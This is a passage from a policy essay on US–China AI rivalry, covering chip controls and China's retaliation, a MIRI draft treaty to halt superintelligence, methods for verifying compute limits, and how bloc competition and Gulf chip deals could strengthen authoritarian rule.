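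A developer could make its compute harder to attack by moving it underground or spreading training over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost up to several hundred billion dollars in total, and that hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it. This argument is persuasive for the next few years, but if training across many sites became efficient, a rival would have to attack much more of the country to stop it.

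Delaney tried to estimate how likely the strategy is to work. He put the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at 70%, the chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25%

By the same figures, the chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down is about 17%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show the risk a government would take by relying on sabotage to keep the peace. Even if he is right that attacks, once begun, are more likely to succeed than fail, the odds are only three to two.

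### Whether pressure frightens a rival or makes it bargain

The security dilemma gives another reason to doubt the entente. Steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when outsiders can't tell weapons for defence from weapons for attack. This is true of AI, since the same model can serve either purpose. If democracies restrict chips and arm themselves with AI, China may speed up its own programme, and the democracies may take this as proof that they were right to hurry.

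China could understand Amodei's 2024 essay correctly and still feel threatened, because he wrote openly of military superiority, isolating adversaries and an "eternal 1991". This differs from the security dilemma, which starts from misunderstanding. Hotlines and inspections can reassure a government that wrongly fears attack, but they do less for one that has correctly understood a plan to end its system of rule. Amodei's 2026 conditions are milder, and a promise to leave China's government alone, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would address the fear more directly, but either would still have to overcome the commitment problem.

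Anthropic and Aschenbrenner argue the opposite, that a government bargains seriously only when it can't expect to win. The Cold War offers some support. In 1983 the United States began placing new medium-range missiles in Western Europe to match Soviet ones, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks. It returned in 1985, and two years later both countries agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of this kind. Historians disagree about how much the American missiles mattered compared with Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to cut military spending. The United States also gave up its own missiles, so it was offering equal terms rather than the benefits of a lasting lead. In 1946, when the Soviet Union was much further behind, it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

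These two views are hard to test because they predict much the same behaviour at first. China would race to catch up whether it was frightened or still hoped to win. The views differ over what China would do if catching up became hopeless, but China is still only months behind in AI models.

### What China has done under chip controls

China first responded to the American chip controls of October 2022 by complaining to the World Trade Organization that December. In May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron. That August it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and other electronics. In December 2024, one day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers.

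China's strongest countermeasure is restricting exports of rare earths, 17 metals that go into magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven of them, in response to Trump's tariffs rather than to chip controls. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve rare earth exports faster, and the United States lifted the software restrictions.

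A larger confrontation began in September 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It would also review case by case any use in advanced chips or in AI with military potential. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to suspend these measures for a year.

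The pattern of retaliation supports the security-dilemma objection. China has also invested heavily in self-sufficiency, including a $47.5 billion chip fund in 2024, and for most of 2026 it kept out American chips that Washington was willing to sell. But China began this effort before the American controls, setting up its first national chip fund in 2014 and announcing its plan to lead in advanced manufacturing, including chips, in 2015. The controls made this existing policy more urgent, and China might have continued it at a slower pace without them.

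There is little evidence that the controls have made China more willing to accept rules. China held its first formal talks on AI with the United States in Geneva in May 2024, where its officials complained about American restrictions. It then suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, but in November Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States has never offered China chips in return for accepting rules, so none of this shows that China would reject such an offer. Anthropic can also say that the lead has been too small to change Beijing's mind. That may be true, but Anthropic has not said how large a lead would be enough, so a Chinese refusal could not disprove the claim.

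There is no publicly confirmed case of China sabotaging an American training run, though secret sabotage would be hard to recognise. But China appears to have prepared for attacks on the infrastructure that data centres need. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into energy, water and communications networks to be able to disrupt these networks in a crisis. The agencies linked the break-ins to a possible military conflict, not to AI.

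Rare earths give China a threat that doesn't depend on how good its AI is. In the worked example, if B could withhold something worth 25 to A after A's lead had matured, A would have a reason to give B a share, and B would have less reason to act early. But this threat may not last. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. As other countries build mines, refineries and magnet factories, the threat will weaken, which gives Beijing a reason to use it soon.

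## 2025 and 2026: proposals to agree on rules with China from the start

The main argument for agreeing on rules with China from the start is that a weaker state that can't trust a promise about what it will receive later does best to bargain while it can still do the stronger one some harm. By the end of 2024 the American and Chinese governments had agreed on very little, and researchers outside government have written most of the detailed plans.

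### What the two governments had agreed

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

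The understanding on nuclear weapons took longer. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that humans would control any decision to use their nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to say the same. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, a year after the California summit. The understanding is one sentence long, and neither government is known to want AI to make such decisions. It doesn't define human control, and neither side can check whether the other complies.

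The two governments also supported each other's UN resolutions on AI in 2024, an American one on safe systems and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI. Neither resolution is binding. The two governments seem able to agree when they give up nothing by doing so, but this is little evidence of whether either would accept a limit on its own developers.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

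Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a limit as a full treaty with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the research institute MIRI and doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence before building it. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. Their treaty would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

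Every country could join, but an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would be in charge. It would appoint the head of a technical body that ran the system day to day. The council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by the two countries alone would probably last a couple of years before developers in a third country caught up, so they want the United States and China to press all other countries to take part.

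The main limits apply to training, measured by the number of operations a computer performs:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as self-driving cars and medicine |
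| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, three times the ceiling, and OpenAI used about 20 times the ceiling for GPT-4 in 2023.

Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to registered sites that inspectors could visit. Each country would submit a register of these chips within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them.

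The chip limit makes the training limit enforceable. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, so an unregistered group of 16 running at full speed would reach the two thresholds as follows:

16 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ would take 100 times as long, or about two years

More efficient training methods would gradually defeat this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take 1/81 as many, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. The treaty therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they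 worked, which might be feasible because the leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff. But the research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the plan. They are also the hardest to check, because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the forbidden work.

If one member suspected another of a breach, the treaty would provide for these steps:

1. The accused country acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
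2. The council can order an inspection, and the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require the country to give up hardware and can call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence can take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate if the action was necessary and proportionate.

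The second and third steps are seriously flawed because the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. Baruch objected to this kind of veto in 1946. The draft borrows its inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

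If one great power suspected the other of breaking the treaty, it would have only its own intelligence services and the right to attack. In this hardest case, the treaty therefore relies on much the same threat as the sabotage strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues. It would still improve on sabotage alone, because years of chip registers and inspection records would make it easier to tell a secret project from an ordinary data centre.

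The agreement is designed to be difficult to leave. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking machines. A great power that had decided to race would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install shutdown switches in each other's data centres, though each would then worry that the other might use them in a war over something else.

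The draft may also be getting out of date. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview suggests that models' hacking abilities are close to or past that point.

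No government has proposed anything like this treaty, and its drafters admit that the political will doesn't exist. They suggest a gradual route, in which the two presidents would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and banks. Their governments would then open direct lines between AI officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres, and announce large training runs in advance, with limits to come later. The early steps would be worth taking even if the limits never followed, because they address one of Fearon's causes of war, that each side knows its own strength better than its rival does.

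### An agency and a chip treaty that China might join later

Belfield would let AI development continue and would probably bring China in last. He proposes four institutions:

1. *National regulators* would examine any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's ceiling, and could eventually refuse to let a company train or release it.
2. *An International AI Agency*, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards, monitor compliance and help countries use AI.
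3. *A Secure Chips Agreement* would forbid members to sell large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
4. *A project led by the United States*, with allied governments and private companies, would train the most advanced models.

The plan combines all three orders. The chip agreement is an open club, since China could in principle regain access to chips by meeting the standards, an option China has never had under American export controls. The allied project is lead-first. The joint element comes last, when the project would reach agreements with adversaries after absorbing its Western competitors. Belfield rejects a project run jointly with China as "neither feasible nor desirable". He also expects the agency to start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about the chip controls and American fear of spies.

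Belfield argues that a country that collected chips and then broke the rules would soon fall behind if it were cut off from new ones. Its existing chips would keep working, but each new generation is much better than the last. The threat of a cutoff works well against a country such as the United Arab Emirates, but less well against China, which makes chips of its own.

Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten China less than an American one. An American president could not easily plan a surprise attack if a dozen allied governments and companies had to know about it, and the project could show China edited versions of its safety assessments. But he also expects the United States to make the final decisions, as it does for the F-35 fighter, which it developed with allies. China would be relying on countries such as Canada and the Netherlands to restrain Washington. The project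 would still aim for a clear lead, so any promise to China would face the same commitment problem.

### How compliance could be checked

Both plans depend on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the possible methods, assuming that a well-funded government is trying to cheat. An inspector has to find the chips, then show that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run.

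Finding the chips would take little new technology. Each country would declare the chips it has, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because anyone cheating could split a training run among many small sites but would still need chips from one of a few manufacturers. Export controls help by keeping chips in fewer countries, which leaves fewer governments to persuade. Smuggling would make the first count much harder, because Chinese officials might not know where all the smuggled chips were.

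Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether the log was honest. They would then add up the hours that the log didn't explain and check whether these were enough for a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s that run at 40% of their full speed:

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations per day

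The site could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days. If inspectors accounted for 99% of its work over a year, more than three and a half days would remain unexplained, enough time for a run that breaks MIRI's limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield's rules begin, would take the whole site more than nine months, too long to hide in the remaining 1%. A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one, though the loose one allows more dangerous models. Both limits are harder to verify at larger sites.

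The table summarises the methods as Scher and Thiergart judged them in late 2024.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips are still where they should be | Possible immediately, with access to the site |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any kind of violation | Possible now, with many precedents |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can answer users' questions but can't join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
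| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is, from how fast it answers distant servers | Needs better protection against tampering |
| A sealed processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip's work matches what the owner declared | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether a data centre's log is honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
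| Testing a model inside a secure part of a chip | That inspectors tested the real model, without seeing its secrets | Simple versions close, but current chips might not resist a state's hackers |

Intelligence agencies would add satellite pictures, intercepted messages and records of electricity use. These can reveal a large undeclared site, but not what its chips are computing. American and Soviet arms control relied on satellites in the 1970s, before either side would let inspectors in.

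Most of the technical methods would need years of work, but Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access can often do without them. Governments, however, fear that inspectors would also see military plans or a company's methods. Sealed processors could confirm that a rule was being kept without revealing anything else. Work on them has to begin long before a treaty exists, and the safeguards that the Chip Security Act would require could be a first step.

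Scher and Thiergart also concede to supporters of a lead that if export controls and strict security kept advanced AI inside the United States, Washington could regulate it alone and might not need an international agreement, at least for a while. But Chinese models are only months behind, so advanced AI isn't confined to the United States.

### Détente between the two powers

The historian Niall Ferguson wants the American and Chinese governments to use their joint dominance of AI to keep models as capable as Mythos Preview from spreading to anyone else. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together. Ferguson argues that China needs talks more than the Soviet Union did at a similar stage. The Soviets waited until they had caught up before discussing limits, but China is behind and exposed to an American cyberattack now.

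Ferguson thinks Xi might otherwise act first. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist, which might bring the island's chip factories under its control without an invasion. He believes this crisis is much closer than most experts assume, but his evidence for that is thin. It consists largely of what he thinks a Marxist-Leninist leader would fear and an article in which China's head of state security called for protecting strategic assets from the risks of new technology.

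Anthropic could accept half of this argument, since it also expects China to bargain because China is behind. But Ferguson wants Washington to offer restraint now, while Anthropic wants the United States to get further ahead first. The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan is a problem for both positions, because the Soviet Union was far behind and preferred to catch up. Ferguson's proposal also has very little time to work. He cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. If a Chinese company published the weights of such a model, no agreement could stop it from spreading, so China would have to restrain its open-weight developers almost as soon as talks began.

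### Rules for every country

An agreement between two powers would still leave out most of the world. Jordan Ryan, a former UN official writing for the Toda Peace Institute, objects to Amodei's coalition on similar grounds in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). He points out that a disease designed with an AI model would infect people whatever their government's alliances. He also argues that inspectors need to see into the places where the danger is, which may be outside the coalition, and that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Poor countries have weak hospitals and poorly defended computer networks, yet Amodei's essay mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

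Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verifying advanced AI and wants the most exposed countries to help set testing standards. A body with broader membership than any coalition would have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. He recognises that verification is hard and cites the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for that treaty before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He sees this difficulty as a reason to begin early.

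He is right that a coalition can't protect its members from a dangerous model trained outside it. The nuclear precedent only partly supports his point about authorship. Countries without the bomb helped secure the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promises of civilian technology and disarmament, but most joined a text that the two superpowers had largely written. How many countries need to agree also depends on the danger. A small group could agree on limits for training, since only a few countries can train the most advanced models, but rules on use and preparations for attacks must involve far more countries because anyone can misuse a published model.

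### China's proposals

The Chinese government also says that every country should have a part in making the rules. On 26 July 2025, China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, three days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan called for shared infrastructure, open-source models, common standards, safety testing and a central role for the UN. It did not propose binding limits on military or police use of AI.

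China proposed a new international organisation at the same time, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among them. The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

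Xi told a conference the next day that the organisation responded to calls from developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars and called for AI to stay under human control, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported. He criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security, a criticism Beijing makes of American chip controls.

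Xinhua, a state news agency, has every reason to make the organisation sound important, yet its account describes only aims and principles. It mentions no inspections, penalties or limits on training. The founding members make up about 15% of the UN's membership, and the United States is not among those named. The organisation may matter more as a way for China to win friends and customers. Governments that learn to use AI through Chinese courses may later buy Chinese equipment, and at the same conference Huawei showed a new system that links many of its chips to train large models.

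The offer still has some value to the countries that accept it, because China was offering them training and membership while the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped their chip imports. But the organisation doesn't require China to limit itself, so for the dispute over sequence it provides little evidence of whether China would accept such limits.

### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others discuss policy, with the first meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI and cannot make binding rules.

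China supported the new bodies. The United States accepted their creation but told the UN a month later that it rejected any attempt at centralised global governance of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States, which has most of the world's compute, therefore opposes the only AI bodies open to every state, even though they can't constrain it. It has been more willing to talk to China directly, and the two governments announced their own dialogue in September 2026.

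A scientific panel could still help the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement later. They would need to agree on which AI abilities are dangerous before limiting them, and each would accept that judgment more easily from an international group than from its rival.

### Would China cheat?

There are good reasons to worry that a government would break such an agreement. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in the 1970s and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw Chinese intrusions fall for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. These cases are mainly evidence against agreements that rely on trust. Treaties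 with inspections have done better. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, each superpower let the other's inspectors watch the gates of one of its missile factories for years.

Even perfect detection might come too late. If a country expelled the inspectors from a registered site with 100,000 H100s, the chips, running at 40% of full speed, would pass MIRI's limit in about seven hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in a month. Baruch had worried about having only twelve months' warning. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, which could stretch the warning to a decade or more, but decided that ordinary users would lose too much. Their plan therefore depends on governments being ready to act within days, and nuclear treaties have rarely worked that fast.

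### China's political system

Another objection is that the rules would be hard to enforce inside China. The Communist Party controls the courts, and there is no free press or opposition to expose a secret government project. An engineer who reported one to foreigners could be imprisoned for life or executed for espionage. MIRI's draft would give whistleblowers and their families asylum, but they would first have to leave China. American programmes leak more often, so China would learn more from whistleblowers than the United States would.

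The Chinese government can, however, control its companies. It kept Nvidia's chips out for most of 2026, even though many of those companies wanted them, and it could probably stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from training a forbidden model faster than an American president could stop OpenAI. Checking that the state itself complies would be harder. China has accepted hundreds of foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though mostly at sites it had declared.

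The United States also has trouble making lasting commitments. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president may withdraw from it. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that the United States would keep an agreement after the next election.

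### Legitimacy for an authoritarian government

An equal seat on MIRI's council would give Beijing a veto over the world's AI rules, including those that apply to democracies. The proposal would also centralize control of chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these powers could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that the present course is worse because a race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the world would have accepted the monitoring for much less benefit.

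Like O'Keefe's safety rules, the treaty would not help people China already represses, because facial recognition needs far less computing than its limits allow. China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that helped them.

Cold War governments kept arms control and human rights apart, and the nuclear treaties did not cover Soviet political prisoners. In 1975, three years after the first limits on long-range missiles, the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act. It signed partly because the act recognised Europe's post-war borders, but the act also included promises on human rights. Soviet dissidents formed groups to monitor whether the government kept those promises. The government jailed many of them, but they and Western governments could now cite commitments it had signed.

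## 2025 and 2026: how competition between blocs could strengthen authoritarian rule

The Helsinki groups formed during a period of détente, when the Soviet government wanted trade and recognition from the West. A long contest over AI could instead strengthen authoritarian rule by giving rulers an excuse for repression, leading democracies to arm friendly dictators and pushing excluded states towards Chinese suppliers. It could also weaken democracy in the United States, which would hold most of the democracies' lead in AI.

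### Outside pressure as an excuse for repression

The closest evidence comes from economic sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions and Political Repression*, Peksen and Drury argue that sanctions backfire because they increase a regime's power to coerce and give its leaders reasons to use it. A ruler can steer scarce goods to soldiers and police, blame foreigners for the shortages and treat critics as foreign agents. Falling incomes may also bring protests, which the police suppress. In *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation*, Wood (2008) studied the years 1976 to 2001 and also concluded that sanctions have often made human rights worse.

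The problem continued after Western governments replaced many broad embargoes with asset freezes and travel bans. The estimates below cover sanctions that the UN, the United States or the EU imposed over democracy or human rights between 1990 and 2021. They are based on comparing countries in 60 cases of new sanctions with countries that were not sanctioned that year, giving most weight to those with a similar record of coups, disputed elections, protests and civil conflict.

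| Estimated effect | Year of sanctions | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral democracy (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Freedom from torture, killing and arbitrary imprisonment (scale of about −3.5 to 5.5) | −0.26 | −0.22 | −0.19 |

A fall of 0.08 in electoral democracy is larger than Hungary's fall of 0.05 in 2010, the year Viktor Orbán returned to power. The second row is less reliable because the sanctioned countries were already on a somewhat different path before the sanctions began.

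Governments usually impose such sanctions when a ruler is already cracking down, so repression that would have happened anyway can look like an effect of the sanctions. Gutmann and Neumeier (2016) modelled which countries the United States chooses to sanction and, after accounting for this, found no general harm to human rights. Women's rights improved on average. Most studies still find harm, but its size depends a good deal on how researchers separate the effect of sanctions from the existing crackdown.

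Chip controls resemble these sanctions only slightly. They deny China a few products and leave most of its trade alone, so they don't cause the shortages and unrest that sanctions can. Their purpose is also different. The United States justifies them mainly on military grounds, which makes them closer to the sanctions Western governments imposed over other matters, such as weapons or drug trafficking. For those sanctions, the same method of comparison shows no strong effect on democracy or human rights.

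Djankov and Su (2024) find that sanctions meant to prevent or end wars, or to combat terrorism, deter fairly well, while those over human rights or democratic stability tend to fail. This makes sense, because a ruler can give up a weapons programme and stay in office but might not survive a free election. A coalition that demanded an end to repression would be closer to the human rights cases. Amodei's 2026 conditions on repression would not require elections, but they would still take away tools that a frightened government relies on.

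In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also argues that democracies should help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese officials often accuse dissidents of working for foreign powers, usually without good evidence. A public plan like this from the head of a leading American AI company would make the accusation easier to believe.

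China has already tightened some restrictions in the name of technological rivalry. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, extended the definition of spying to any documents or data related to national security. But legislators received the first draft of that law in August 2022, two months before the United States imposed its chip controls, and the mass internment in Xinjiang began five years before the controls. The chip controls may have given Beijing another justification for repression, but there is little sign that they caused much additional repression.

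### Chips for friendly autocracies

During the Cold War, Western governments often kept aiding dictators who might otherwise have turned to the Soviet Union. In 2004 the political scientist Thad Dunning found that aid to sub-Saharan Africa was associated with a small improvement in democracy between 1987 and 1997, but not between 1975 and 1986. He argued that donors could credibly threaten to withdraw aid only once recipients could no longer turn to the Soviet Union. If the same is true of AI, competition with China would make it harder for democracies to attach conditions to the chips they supply.

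The United States has so far attached conditions about China and security. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, the Emirati agreement included plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and the Saudi one included more than $80 billion of investment through deals between companies. In one year the Emirates would import ten times as many chips as the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed a country over three years.

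The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced their deal before settling its security terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the first large sales, of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements meant to keep the chips and their computing power from China. No published term of either country's agreement restricts how the two monarchies use AI on their own citizens.

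This omission matters because of how the Gulf monarchies already use technology. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that ToTok, a messaging app with corporate links to G42, was a spying tool for Emirati intelligence. The app's founders denied this. CNAS wants to stop China from getting computing power that could strengthen authoritarian regimes, yet it recommends more data centres in the Gulf. The safeguards it proposes there are meant to keep the monarchies from overtaking the United States in compute, so these measures wouldn't protect Emirati or Saudi dissidents.

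Amodei worries about undemocratic countries with large data centres, because their governments could seize the buildings and use the AI inside. He ranks this danger below China and democracies' own misuse of AI, and just above AI companies. But in a 2025 memo that *Wired* obtained, he told staff that his company, Anthropic, would seek Gulf investment even though it would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September. Its shares don't give Qatar control of Claude, but Anthropic was under the same competitive pressure that governments face, because rivals were already taking Gulf money.

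### What members of Pax Silica promise

Countries can join Pax Silica regardless of regime type. The State Department launched the group in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. Its founders included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea; Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Gulf News' *Major move* reported that Saudi Arabia was still not a member that month but had a separate AI deal with Washington. By its second summit in June, the group included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan among the members.

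The founding Pax Silica declaration, reprinted in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, commits its signatories to fair markets, secure supply chains and trusted data networks. It also calls for protecting sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". A later version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website omits that phrase and changes "coercive dependencies" to "excessive dependencies". These changes may have made it easier for countries that trade heavily with China to sign. Neither version sets conditions on surveillance or on how members treat their citizens.

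Two further documents from 2026 don't fill the gap. In June, 35 economies signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* that lists the rule of law, entrepreneurship and innovation as shared values. They plan to explore exporting AI systems together, but set no limits on what buyers may do with them. On 15 November, ten members signed a declaration in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today printed in *Secure Foundations* (2026). They promised to protect technology from hostile outsiders and proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, supply-chain security hubs, and security and resilience. V-Dem classifies four of the ten signatories (India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) as autocracies.

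A supply-chain group doesn't have to choose its members by their human rights records. Bean finds few tangible results from this one so far, and notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. The Gulf agreements matter more because they involve large numbers of chips.

Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* describes an Emirati proposal for a platform that would let members verify where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. If members agreed that authorised use excluded tracking dissidents, the platform could help enforce that rule. Nobody in the group has proposed such a rule, however, and the platform would be much better at locating chips than at showing why a police force was analysing someone's messages.

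The best defence of the Gulf agreements is that refusing the chips would protect few people. Emirati and Saudi police could already watch their citizens, facial recognition needs relatively little computing power, and American companies will use most of the Abu Dhabi campus for customers elsewhere. That defence weakens as surveillance moves from recognising faces to reading everyone's messages, which takes far more computing power. By then the United States will have delivered many of the chips, so it will have less to bargain with.

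### States that turn to Chinese systems

A government that can't buy American AI may buy Chinese AI instead. Some of the clearest evidence comes from countries where American companies don't offer their chatbots. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing products and had to infer these shares from incomplete data, but its estimates fit the idea that exclusion pushes users towards Chinese AI.

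Countries with access to American AI also use Chinese open-weight models, because they are cheap and good. A study by MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open-weight models in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16% for American developers. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built its latest model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, after using American models for earlier versions. Singapore is a founding member of Pax Silica and can buy almost any American system. This counts against CNAS's claim that American supply can crowd out China's technological influence, at least for models that anyone can download.

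The danger of pushing states towards China is greater for models and telecoms than for advanced chips, because Huawei can't make enough AI chips even for China. A state that the United States refuses to supply with chips today may have to wait years for a Chinese data centre as large as one built with American chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, but her office withdrew the statement within a day.

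The effect of Chinese systems on repression depends mostly on the government that receives them. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter studied countries that received communications technology from Huawei. Autocracies then repressed people more online, but democracies did not. A free press and independent courts seem to have prevented this in the democracies. The finding fits the export research by Beraja and colleagues, in which autocracies facing unrest sought out Chinese surveillance AI.

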